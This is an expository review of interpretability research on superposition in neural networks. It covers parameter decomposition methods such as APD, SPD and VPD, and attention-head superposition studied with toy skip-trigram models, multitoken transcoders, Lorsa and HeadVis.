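Wˡ ≈ Σ_c Uˡ_c (Vˡ_c)ᵀ

Each term is a rank-one piece that reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which superposition requires. In the two-layer toy network, a piece of an input matrix has 1,025 numbers, while a full-size component has 100,000.

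Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also replaces the gradient estimates. For each piece, a very small network predicts its causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies every piece by a random number between g and 1, and the resulting network must still give the original output. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. A penalty pushes the importances down. Over many training steps, SPD samples the combinations of removals that APD could not check.

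Bushnaq and colleagues switched on one input at a time in the two-layer network. In each layer's input matrix, a different piece became important for each of the 100 inputs, so the pieces in the two layers that match the same input clearly belong together. SPD also succeeded on a network with 102 functions and 51 neurons in three layers, where APD had struggled. The results depended on the random starting point, and in the two-layer network the pieces' contributions were slightly too large, for reasons the researchers don't understand.

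They conclude that SPD can identify mechanisms that span layers. But SPD only found the part of each mechanism within each layer, and the researchers joined the parts using what they knew about the task. Nobody has a list of the functions a language model computes, so an algorithm would have to group the parts.

SPD has its own bias towards functions that sit in a single layer. A function whose neurons sit in two layers needs two important pieces in the input matrices instead of one, so it incurs twice the penalty there. Bushnaq and colleagues would like a loss that favours single layers less. They also suggest using rank-one pieces that run through every matrix in the network, which would remove the need to match pieces from different layers afterwards.

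The two methods give different results for the output matrices, even though this network was supposed to have known answers. APD divided the matrices by function. SPD produced 50 pieces that are all important for every input, and its developers treat these as one block that covers both layers. They think APD's division was a mistake caused by a poor choice of k. One critic objected that SPD had explained only the easy half, which is how the network reads 100 inputs from 1,000 dimensions, where their directions barely overlap. For this critic, the puzzle is how 50 neurons can supply 100 outputs.

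### What a component across two layers would mean

Pieces of different layers work together every time in a multi-step circuit or in amplification, as well as in cross-layer superposition. So if an algorithm grouped pieces from layers 5 and 6 of a language model because the feature "French question" always needs both, the grouping would not establish cross-layer superposition.

SPD would probably miss redundancy between layers. If either of two layers is enough for a computation, SPD can mark one layer's piece as necessary and the other's as removable. This lowers the penalty, and the decomposition then shows the computation in only one layer.

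But each piece has an explicit reading direction, so an analyst can check whether layer 6's piece reads layer 5's result or only the original inputs.

The two-layer toy network is a poor test case for joint decomposition, because each function's input and output share the same direction. Suppose an input is 1 and the first layer adds 0.3 towards the answer. A second layer that reads along that direction receives 1.3, so it partly responds to the first layer's output. The second layer could avoid this by reading at a slight angle, but the contribution measure can't show whether it does, because it covers only direct paths from an input through one neuron to an output. The toy network may therefore combine shared computation with amplification.

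### Does the toy network compute in superposition?

There is also doubt about whether the network really computes more functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues called what it does "compressed computation" because they suspected that it depends less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. (Newgas used the same term for his AND networks, which have a different task.)

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues, 2025) traces the network's success to an unintended feature of the set-up. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular, and the dot product between two of them is typically about 0.03 in size. An input of 1 therefore raises or lowers each of the other 99 outputs by about 0.03. The MLPs can reduce the training error by cancelling some of these unwanted changes,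 without computing any more functions.

In matrix form, let W_E write the inputs to the stream and W_U read the outputs from it. The stream alone delivers W_U W_E x, and the correct answer is x + ReLU(x), so the MLPs have to supply

ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_U W_E.

Bhagat and colleagues separated the two terms and varied the size of M. They compared the trained network with a baseline that gives each neuron one function and ignores the other 50 functions. The trained network's advantage grew with M and disappeared when they removed M, which is strong evidence that the advantage comes from the leakage. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote both this critique and the paper that introduced the toy network.

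Later work argues that a network of this kind probably does compute in superposition when trained with a different loss. The task may therefore still be useful for testing decomposition methods, but this doesn't change the conclusion about the networks that APD and SPD decomposed.

The two-layer network has the same task, the same kind of random directions and therefore the same leakage. If the objection applies there too, APD and SPD still found weights in two layers that serve one function, but they did not show that the layers together compute more functions than they have neurons, which is what makes cross-layer superposition hard to detect. The hand-built network avoids the problem only because it has no superposition.

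### From toy networks to language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on SPD. It removes unimportant pieces at random, but also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

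The model's 24 attention and MLP matrices were divided into 38,912 rank-one pieces. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and an average token needed 205 of them. Storing all the pieces takes between 60 and 150 million numbers, whereas 10,000 full-size APD components would take about 280 billion.

The decomposition is only moderately accurate. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71, which rises to 2.84 when random masks weaken the unimportant pieces and to 2.99 when the importances themselves serve as masks. The original model had already reached those losses after about 27% and 9% of its training. The search for damaging removals also succeeds if it runs for long enough. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the output differs from the original, is 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Some pieces that VPD marks as unimportant therefore matter in certain combinations,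 though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

Unlike transcoders, VPD does give a stable count. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use. (This count uses a different threshold from the figure of 10,000.)

Bushnaq and colleagues list no component that spans layers among their main results. Each piece still lies within one matrix. An attention matrix covers all the heads in its layer, so a piece can span several heads but not several layers. The researchers developed an algorithm for grouping pieces into larger components but rarely used it, because single pieces were usually interpretable without it.

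Instead, they connect pieces in different layers with attribution graphs, which suit multi-step circuits. A computation shared by two layers would appear in such a graph as separate pieces that take similar inputs and influence the same later pieces, and an analyst would have to notice the resemblance.

Decomposing larger models in full takes "vast compute", according to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by Vigouroux and Sharkey. Their targeted method finds only the components that process chosen inputs and leaves everything else to one large catch-all component. They tested it on toy models and on language models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. From a four-block model, they extracted a smaller one that handles only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. If the chosen inputs were French questions, the same method could show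 which pieces of neighbouring layers the model needs and what each piece takes as input.

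## Can a few attention heads hold more behaviours than there are heads?

Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but only 12 attention heads, so if each head handled only one attentional feature, a layer could hold just 12. Sharing features between heads might raise that number. The heads in a layer can't use each other's output, so they can share a feature only by adding their outputs together. Researchers have mostly studied this in toy models with two to four heads, where they can work out the whole computation by hand.

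### One source token, several answers

The usual test case is the skip-trigram, written [A]…[B] → [C]. It means that if A appeared anywhere earlier and the current token is B, the next token should be C. A single head mixes up "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", which are skip-trigrams that share the source token "keep".

The same problem arises with [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5]. Let v be the changes that a head makes to the logits when it attends to token 0. The head adds a₁v when the current token is 1 and a₂v when it is 2, where a₁ and a₂ are its attention weights on token 0. Attention weights are never negative, so if v favours 4 over 5, it does so in both cases. The head could also attend to the current token and write something specific to that token, but it would then write the same thing in sequences that contain no 0.

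Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* calls such skip-trigrams OV-incoherent, because the OV part would have to write different things for the same source token. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than they would by chance. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, each skip-trigram depended on at least two heads. They interpreted this as superposition and warned against studying any head in isolation. But they didn't yet know what algorithm the heads were using, and their diagrams became unreadable as they added skip-trigrams.

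### Two heads that cancel

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* described an algorithm that needs only two heads, no matter how many answers share the source token. The table illustrates the algorithm with invented numbers.

| 0 appeared earlier? | Current token | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | attends to 1, adds 10 to the logit of 4 | attends to 0, writes nothing | 10 for token 4 |
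| No | 1 | attends to 1, adds 10 to the logit of 4 | attends to 1, subtracts 10 from the logit of 4 | 0 for every token |
| Yes | 2 | attends to 2, adds 10 to the logit of 5 | attends to 0, writes nothing | 10 for token 5 |
| No | 2 | attends to 2, adds 10 to the logit of 5 | attends to 2, subtracts 10 from the logit of 5 | 0 for every token |

Head 0 always predicts as if a 0 had appeared. Head 1 cancels that prediction unless a 0 did appear. Head 1's QK circuit can switch between these cases with fixed attention scores, such as 20 for token 0, 10 for the current token and 0 for all other tokens. Attention then goes almost entirely to the 0 if there is one, and otherwise to the current token.

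With 12 possible tokens, a lead of 10 gives the correct token a probability of 99.95%, and larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Adding [0]…[3] → [6] requires each head to write something for one more token, but it doesn't require a third head.

After working this out, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least if superposition means that features are directions in activation space. The doubt makes sense because the number of behaviours depends on how the model is described. Described as a list of skip-trigrams, the model holds many behaviours in two heads. It can also be described as having only two behaviours, with one head predicting from the current token and the other cancelling that prediction unless a 0 has appeared. The scheme also doesn't rely on sparsity. Three features in two neurons interfere when they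 are active together, whereas these heads make no errors however often the skip-trigrams occur.

In trained models, each head takes a subset of the skip-trigrams, rather than one head predicting and the other cancelling. One head might predict after a 1 and cancel after a 2, while the other does the reverse. Both would then look polysemantic, and every skip-trigram would need both heads, which fits what the researchers had seen in May. One commenter on later work concluded that when a behaviour is spread over several heads, the analyst may not have understood the algorithm.

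The toy set-up may also need more heads than an ordinary transformer would. Its embeddings are trivial, so the current token can raise a different token's logit only through a head. In an ordinary transformer, the current token can also do this directly, because its vector reaches the output through the residual stream. That direct path could replace head 0, so one head would be enough.

Removing heads one at a time gives a misleading picture of this circuit. In a sequence that contains a 0 and ends in 1, removing head 1 leaves the prediction of 4 unchanged, even though head 1 is the only head that attends to the 0. An analyst who tested only such sequences would conclude that head 0 implements the whole skip-trigram. But in sequences without a 0, removing head 1 would make the model predict 4 after every 1.

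### Identifying a pair of tokens

Greenspan and Wynroe proposed another reason for heads to share work, which they called OV-coherent superposition. Mathwin and colleagues list it as a separate form of attention head superposition in *Gated Attention Blocks*. In skip-trigrams with a shared source, the right output depends on the current token. Greenspan and Wynroe instead kept the current token fixed and made the right output depend on two earlier tokens.

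The sequences consist of the numbers 0 to 11 and end with a 0. Two of the earlier tokens are signals from 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, and the tokens from 5 to 11 are noise. At the final 0, the model has to identify which of the ten possible pairs of signals appeared. A one-layer model with two heads solved this perfectly.

Each head ranked the signals in a strict order and attended to the highest-ranked one present. One head's order was 2, 3, 4, 1 and the other's was nearly always the reverse. So if a head attends to its second-ranked signal, its first-ranked signal must be absent. The table lists the pairs that remain possible, in an idealised version of what the heads write.

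| Signal attended to | Pairs promoted by the first head | Pairs promoted by the second head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-1 | 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-4 |
| 2 | 1-2, 2-2, 2-3, 2-4 | 2-2 |
| 3 | 1-3, 3-3, 3-4 | 2-3, 3-3 |
| 4 | 1-4, 4-4 | 2-4, 3-4, 4-4 |

If the signals are 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3 and promotes three pairs. The second attends to 4 and also promotes three. 3-4 is the only pair both heads promote, so it gets the highest total. The reversed orders also ensure that the heads attend to different signals whenever the two signals differ.

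A critic pointed out in the comments on this work that one head can do the task if its internal vectors have at least four dimensions, and the heads in the main example had five. The head attends equally to both signals. Each signal adds 3 to the pair made of itself twice and 2 to every other pair that contains it. For the signals 3 and 4, the pair 3-4 gets 4 in total and no other pair gets more than 3. For a repeated 3, the pair 3-3 gets 6 and no other pair gets more than 4.

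The critic's larger objection was that superposition requires more things to represent than there are components, so spreading one task over two components does not qualify. On this view, each head in the model holds about half a feature. One of the two researchers later agreed that distributed representations and interference are not enough for true superposition. He noted, however, that training still produced the shared scheme when a single head would have been enough, and that two heads with only one internal dimension each could also solve the task. The model is therefore a better example of training's tendency to spread a task across heads than of a shortage of heads.

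### Five features in two heads

The toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) comes much closer to superposition in the usual sense. It starts with five attentional features, each defined as a separate head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. The OV matrices are random but fixed, and the attention patterns are redrawn for every example. Both are highly sparse. The target is the combined output of these five heads, passed through a ReLU.

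The model has to reproduce this output with two heads. It receives the five attention patterns as input and learns how much of each to put into each head. The same numbers determine how it combines the five OV matrices. Suppose feature k has attention pattern Aₖ and OV matrix Wₖ, and the pair of numbers mₖ sets its share in the two heads. If X holds the residual stream at every token, the two heads together produce

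Σⱼ Σₖ (mⱼ · mₖ) Aⱼ X Wₖ

before the ReLU. The terms in which j equals k are the five features that the model should compute. In every other term, the model moves the information for feature k between tokens chosen for feature j. A perfect result would need every mₖ to have a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other four, which is impossible for five pairs of numbers in a plane.

When the researchers plotted the five pairs as points, the geometry strongly resembled that in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where five features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature has a dot product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The resemblance is partly due to the set-up, because the model uses the same numbers for the patterns and the OV matrices, so the formula contains the same dot products that govern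 interference between feature directions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the OV matrices were dense, probably because sparse matrices usually write to different output dimensions. Unwanted terms then tend to fall where the active feature writes nothing, and the ReLU can remove the negative ones. With dense matrices, every feature writes to every dimension, so the unwanted terms mix with the wanted ones and the ReLU can't separate them. If so, this kind of attention superposition depends on how sparsely real OV circuits write, as well as on how rarely attentional features are active.

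In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say that a toy model of attention features in superposition partly motivated their later work, which includes multitoken transcoders for trained language models.

### Separating the heads again

Mathwin and colleagues tried to undo the sharing by training a replacement for the attention layer. They worked with OV-incoherent skip-trigrams and illustrated how two heads can hold three of them without the cancellation algorithm. In a version of their illustration with invented numbers, head A writes 10, −10 and 6 to the logits of tokens 4, 5 and 6 when it attends to token 0, and head B writes −10, 10 and 6.

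| Current token | Heads that attend to 0 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | −10 | 6 |
| 2 | B | −10 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | A and B | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Each of the first two skip-trigrams has its own head. The third exists only in the sum of the two heads, whose outputs reinforce each other on token 6 and cancel on tokens 4 and 5, so removing either head destroys it. Each head therefore takes part in two skip-trigrams, as the definition of attention superposition requires. There is some interference, because token 6 gets an unwanted 6 in the first two rows, but larger weights would make this harmless. The same approach would let four heads hold 15 skip-trigrams, one for each combination of heads.

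The replacement is a gated attention block with twice as many heads as the original, and each head has a gate for every pair of tokens. To compute the gate, the block reduces the current token's vector to one number and the source token's vector to another, multiplies the two numbers, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the head's attention weight by the gate, so a gate at 0 stops the head from moving anything from the source token to the current one.

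Training makes the block reproduce the original layer's outputs while penalising open gates. For each pair of tokens, the penalty combines the gates of all heads so that one fully open gate adds less than two half-open ones. This encourages a single head to handle each pair. The heads' value and output weights also have a fixed size, because otherwise training could shrink the gates and compensate with larger weights.

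Mathwin and colleagues trained models with two, three and four heads on three, four and five skip-trigrams respectively. Each dataset had 100,000 sequences of 11 tokens. They counted a head as encoding a skip-trigram if the model still gave the right token the highest logit whichever other heads they removed. In the four-head model, four skip-trigrams had a head of their own and the fifth needed all four heads. They then trained an eight-head gated block to imitate this model, and in that block every skip-trigram had its own head. They got the same result for the two smaller models and for models whose weights they had set by hand to share skip-trigrams through interference.

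These tests may not have found all the sharing. The definition concerns sequences that contain the complete skip-trigram, and a cancelling head makes no difference on those sequences. A layer that used the July 2023 algorithm would therefore pass, with head 0 credited for every skip-trigram. Mathwin and colleagues noticed that their trained models didn't seem to match the interference scheme exactly, but did not investigate what the models did instead.

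They also note that they did not systematically compare the block with an ordinary attention layer that has twice as many heads, or with a gated block trained without the penalty. Eight heads are enough to give each of the five skip-trigrams its own, so the extra heads might account for much of the separation. Many of the new block's heads also seemed to do nothing. Because the block learns from the original layer's outputs, it may produce them by a different method, a weakness it shares with transcoders.

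Several kinds of sharing would escape the penalty. In Greenspan and Wynroe's model, the two heads usually attend to different tokens, so no pair of tokens has two open gates. One commenter raised the case of heads in different layers, which the penalty never compares. Mathwin agreed that variants of the method might help with other kinds of sharing within a layer, but not currently with sharing across layers.

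The same commenter described a case where sharing is unavoidable because one head is too narrow. Suppose three tasks each require copying twice as much information as one head can carry. Three heads can handle them in overlapping pairs, with heads 1 and 2 for the first task, 2 and 3 for the second, and 3 and 1 for the third. Six heads could give every task its own pair, but both arrangements open two gates at a time, so the penalty is the same.

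Heads can also divide a large amount of work without any overlap. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model and found several heads that all attend to the previous token but carry largely different information from that token. This looks like attention superposition if you look only at where the heads attend.

### Who supplies the attention patterns?

The cancellation algorithm proves that two heads can implement far more than two skip-trigrams. The five-into-two model shows that overlapping attentional features can be a better use of two heads than dropping three of the five features. But that model is given its attention patterns, so it doesn't show that a real head could produce the combined patterns from its input tokens.

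The model makes the substantial assumption that its heads can use any weighted sum of the five patterns. If its five points surround the origin, as a pentagon's do, some of the weights in those sums must be negative, which means that the model's heads sometimes attend to tokens by a negative amount. A real softmax head can't do this, because it computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Real heads might get a similar effect from a different arrangement, but they would need QK parts that respond to several unrelated rules at once, and the model doesn't test whether training can find them.

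He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained a single attention layer and let its heads learn where to attend. Each training sequence contained examples that paired some input numbers with a response, and the layer had to predict the response to a new input. A head can do this by attending to examples with similar inputs and averaging their responses. When the layer had two heads, one learned to attend to the most similar examples and the other to the least similar, and the layer subtracted the second head's average from the first's. This gave more accurate predictions than a single head.

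They then trained the layer to predict two responses at once. Each response depended on four of the six input numbers, two of which affected both. With four heads, each response ended up with its own pair of heads. With three, one head added to the prediction for the first response and subtracted from that for the second. The layer still predicted both responses as if it had a separate mechanism for each. The arrangement varied from run to run.

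This head learned to serve two tasks without anyone supplying its attention pattern. But the layer had more heads than tasks, and three heads may be all that the two tasks need. Two heads could each give more weight to similar examples for one response, while the third attends equally to all examples and provides the average subtracted in both predictions. With only one or two heads, the layer used a single compromise set of similarity weights for both responses, with extra weight on the two numbers they had in common. The theory of superposition would predict this compromise for two tasks that are both active in every sequence.

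*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that second-layer heads in another small trained transformer act in superposition. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* gives a reason why heads might share work even when there are plenty of them. It studies transformers trained on sequences governed by several independent hidden factors, which the models represented in perpendicular parts of the residual stream. The correct update for each factor determines only the sum of what the heads write, and training can divide that sum among them in many ways. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined to handle one, and some contributed to several. The outcome depended on the number of heads, the data-generating process and the course of training. Individual heads could look uninterpretable even when their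 combined output was exactly the update the theory predicted, so the paper measures attention for each factor across all the heads together, weighting each head's pattern by what its OV part writes.

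## Are features spread across attention heads in real language models?

Researchers can look for features without treating each head separately by training a dictionary on a whole attention layer and then tracing each feature back to the heads that produced it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) did this on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

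### A question feature from three heads

At each token, a head computes a weighted sum of the value vectors of the tokens it attends to. Kissane and colleagues joined these sums from all of a layer's heads end to end and trained an SAE on the resulting vector. Because each head has its own stretch of the vector, a feature's activation splits into one contribution per head:

f = ReLU(w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … + b)

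Here zₖ is the weighted sum from head k, wₖ is the part of the feature's encoder direction that applies to zₖ, and b is a constant. In GPT-2 Small, these SAEs had between 3 and 21 active features per token, and the researchers judged about 80% of a random sample of features interpretable.

In a small two-layer model, one feature is active inside questions beginning with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely. Over 10 million tokens, three heads each accounted for more than 10% of the variance in its activation. When the feature was strongly active, over 95% of the variance came from the word "Which", so the heads were evidently copying that word forward. By contrast, a single head accounted for 94% of the variance in a feature in the same layer that predicts "board" by induction.

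Several heads contribute to the "Which" feature, as attention superposition requires, but other arrangements would give the same figures. The heads might be redundant, with each copying "Which" well enough on its own. Or they might cover different distances, with one attending a few tokens back and another further. The attribution measures how much each head adds, but not whether the feature would still activate without it.

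Heads that seem to do the same thing may also differ in function. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5. On random repeated text, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the expected token after a single matching token. Head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3 after one match, but more than 0.7 after two or more. Kissane and colleagues then took real text with longer matches and changed a token so that only one match remained. The average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1, but was still 0.43 in head 5.5. Both heads would contribute to the same prediction on a long repeat, although head 5.1 responds strongly only when more than one token matches.

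### What it costs to give each feature one head

An attention-output SAE describes what arrives at a token, but not where it came from. The multitoken transcoder, which Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic described in April 2025, models both. Each of its features has three parts:

- an encoder, which reads the residual stream at every source token j and gives the feature's activation there, a(xⱼ)
- a head-loading vector, which holds one number mₕ for each head h in the layer
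- a decoder direction d, which the feature writes at the destination token.

The head-loading vector combines the heads' real attention patterns into one pattern for the feature. At token i, the feature therefore writes

d Σⱼ (Σₕ mₕ Aʰᵢⱼ) a(xⱼ)

where Aʰᵢⱼ is the attention that head h pays from token i to token j. As an invented example, suppose a "Which" feature has loadings of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three heads, and these heads pay 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of their attention to "Which". The feature's own attention to the word is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.57. If its activation at "Which" is 2, it writes its direction with a strength of 1.14.

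Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to items that break a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction. Several induction features often had nearly identical head loadings, which suggests that the loadings reflect something real about the heads.

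They then trained a version in which each feature could use only the head where its loading was highest. At the same reconstruction error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, because they attended between seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. The researchers called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, and asked readers to treat all these results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

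A feature that three heads move together would need three entries in the restricted dictionary, one for each head, so modest sharing would produce an increase of about two to four times. But redundancy would also add entries. If two heads each move the whole feature, the restricted dictionary still needs an entry for each of them to reproduce the layer's output.

The restriction also removes some flexibility. Many unrestricted features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, perhaps to detect a change between them. A single head can't attend negatively to a token, so these features need at least two attention patterns. They might reflect real cooperation between heads or only be a convenient way for the dictionary to fit the output. The restricted version may also have been harder to train, since a small change in the loadings can suddenly switch a feature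 to another head.

The loss of interpretability is harder to explain by redundancy. If each of two heads could do the whole job alone, a feature restricted to one of them should be about as easy to interpret as a feature that uses both. One would expect messy patterns from restricted features if each head mixes several rules and unrestricted features can separate those rules by combining heads. But the evidence for the loss of interpretability rests on the researchers' visual judgement, and they published no scores for it.

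### Two layers with induction heads

Jermyn and colleagues also used SAEs to look for sharing between layers. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of all the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. A value vector contains what a head would take from a token if it attended to that token. For a fair comparison, they added the L0 of the two single-layer SAEs and combined their errors. The two-layer SAE needed roughly half the L0 at equal error, or had about 0.3 less normalised error at equal L0. They regard this as significant evidence of attention representations that span layers.

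This is good evidence that heads in the two layers read much of the same information, but weak evidence that they compute anything together. A value vector is a linear function of the residual stream at its token, so anything that persists in the stream can appear in the values of both layers, and separate SAEs would count it twice. If nearly every active feature appeared in both layers, merging the duplicates would by itself halve the L0, which is about the reduction the researchers found.

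Such duplication is likely in layers 4 and 10, which they chose because these contained the clearest induction heads. An induction head copies the identity of the token it attends to, so the induction heads in both layers need the same information from the stream. Repeating the test on layers whose heads do different things would show how much of the saving depends on this choice.

Value vectors also don't include the attention patterns. Two heads could take the same information from a token and send it to different places for unrelated purposes. A useful control would be to train separate and joint SAEs on the residual stream that the two layers read. If the joint SAE saved as much there, the result for values would add little to the crosscoder finding that a model's layers share much of their content.

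The outputs of attention heads are more informative than what the heads could read. Jermyn and colleagues also tried attention-output dictionaries with features that cover several layers, alongside a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. This gave a better trade-off between error and L0 than single-layer dictionaries, and somewhat simpler attribution graphs. They count this as some evidence for cross-layer representations in attention outputs, but a later head that copies the same information again would produce the same improvement.

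### Thousands of narrow heads

Multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model. Anthropic's team had first tried to train a wide replacement layer whose heads would learn their own patterns. Some of these heads implemented particular skip-trigrams or seemed to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and the team never overcame the training difficulties.

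He, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more success with a similar idea in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. (This is not the team that trained attention layers on linear regression.) Their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of narrow heads. Each Lorsa head reads one direction of the residual stream, w_V, and writes one direction, w_O. Its activation at token i is

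zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w_V · xⱼ)

and it adds zᵢ w_O to the stream. At each token, only the heads with the largest activations write anything. Training minimises the difference between this sum and the output of the original layer. The QK circuits are as large as those of the original heads, and to limit the cost, each is shared by a group of 64 Lorsa heads in the smaller model and 128 in the larger one.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M, original | Pythia-160M, Lorsa | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa |
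|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 12 | about 6,000 | 32 | about 32,000 |
| Attention patterns | 12 | 96 | 32 | 256 |
| Heads active per token | 12 | 64 | 32 | 128 |
| Parameters | 2.25 million | 18 million | 64 million | 512 million |

A language model wrote explanations of Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia-160M, and He and colleagues scored how well each explanation predicted the behaviour of its head or feature. Lorsa heads scored higher than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

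They next estimated how much of each Lorsa head's output came from each original head in Pythia-160M, and counted how many original heads it took to supply more than 90% of the output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more than three. Although about half needed more than one, the paper's main text describes only about 25% as spread across several heads, which matches the share that needed three or more.

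One Lorsa head predicts "you" by induction, for example after "thank you" has already appeared. It draws almost equally on original heads 5.0 and 5.7, which both perform induction. In a separate test of induction in general, head 5.0 contributed over six times as much as head 5.7, so the balance between the two depends on what they copy. An analyst could still describe each as an induction head without looking at the other. The estimated contributions don't show whether either head could predict "you" alone.

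The share of spread-out heads depends partly on the method. With a 90% cutoff, a Lorsa head that gets 85% of its output from one original head counts as spread over at least two. The estimate also divides each original head's output among the directions that the Lorsa heads write. These directions overlap, and when two are nearly parallel, small errors could misattribute output from one to the other. Running the same analysis on an artificial layer where no feature is spread across heads would show how much spread the method produces by itself.

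He and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the single-head test of the multitoken transcoder. They gave Lorsa copies of the original QK weights and froze them, so that every Lorsa head had to use the attention pattern of one original head. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 11.2% to 12.4%. This increase looks small compared with a doubling or quadrupling of L0, but the two results may not conflict, because a small reduction in error can require many more active features.

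Most Lorsa heads never became active, despite an extensive search for good training settings. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes part of this to the random initial weights, because attention outputs occupy relatively few of the available dimensions. In its experiments, initializing each group of Lorsa heads within the dimensions that one original head uses left far fewer parameters unused and improved reconstruction. Training a Lorsa layer this way might change how its heads divide the work, and therefore the share that draw on several original heads.

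### Many jobs in one head

He and colleagues also list two broader observations as evidence for attention superposition: some heads are polysemantic, and most are hard to interpret. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that either observation implies superposition. HeadVis is an Anthropic tool for examining what an attention head does across a wide range of text, and the paper's case studies use Claude 3.5 Haiku.

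Polysemantic heads are common. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten sparse autoencoder features most strongly tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Only 14 heads had ten closely related features, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. They confirmed one case without the autoencoder. Removing head 10.2 hurt performance more than removing any other head in its layer, both on copying a digit from earlier in the text and on completing the random-looking end of a web address.

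A head can have several unrelated functions without any superposition. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to both French text and computer code, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head's output has many dimensions, so the head can write "French" along one direction and "code" along a perpendicular one. Later layers can then read either one from that head alone.

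Neurons can be polysemantic even when the features' directions are perpendicular, so Luger and colleagues go too far when they say that a polysemantic neuron's need for other neurons is superposition by definition. The contrast between neurons and heads still holds.

Finding more features than heads isn't evidence of superposition, because one head can write many features in separate directions. Each head in Pythia-160M writes up to 64 dimensions, so the 12 heads in a layer could together write 768 perpendicular directions. But the toy models in the previous section ran short of heads because several rules needed different outputs from the same source token.

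The clearest polysemantic head in *HeadVis* was already known to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to an earlier one. It also attends from "776" back to "1" in a year such as 1776, which the model splits into those two tokens, and between the parts of a long word, for example from "ability" to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. Each behaviour starts from a different kind of token, so they rarely compete for the head's attention.

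Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head is also in superposition with others. They suggest trying to split it into three heads that each have one behaviour and together reproduce the original. They were surprised to find that even this simple head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

*Beyond Components* reports several functions inside other well-known heads, including a head that copies names. It splits a head's weights into singular directions, a standard set of perpendicular directions that any matrix has, and finds different functions along different directions. Singular directions are always perpendicular, so their perpendicularity isn't evidence that the model keeps the functions separate.

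A head may also be hard to interpret because of what an earlier layer did. In one passage, a middle-layer head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues found that the head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. They tested this on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

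The passage was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote features for Zambia at "a", which the later head then read. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The attention pattern looked meaningless because it was the second step of a circuit, not because other heads in the layer performed the rest of the behaviour.

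### Behaviours that need many directions

Some heads that seem to do several jobs may do only one. Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct answer and copying its label. It does similar things elsewhere, for instance when the model is about to repeat a sentiment label or name the next speaker in a dialogue. Different features are active in each case, but the head's key weights map features that mark relevant content to similar vectors, even when the features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues guess that in every case the head is finding the relevant item and copying it, though they aren't fully convinced.

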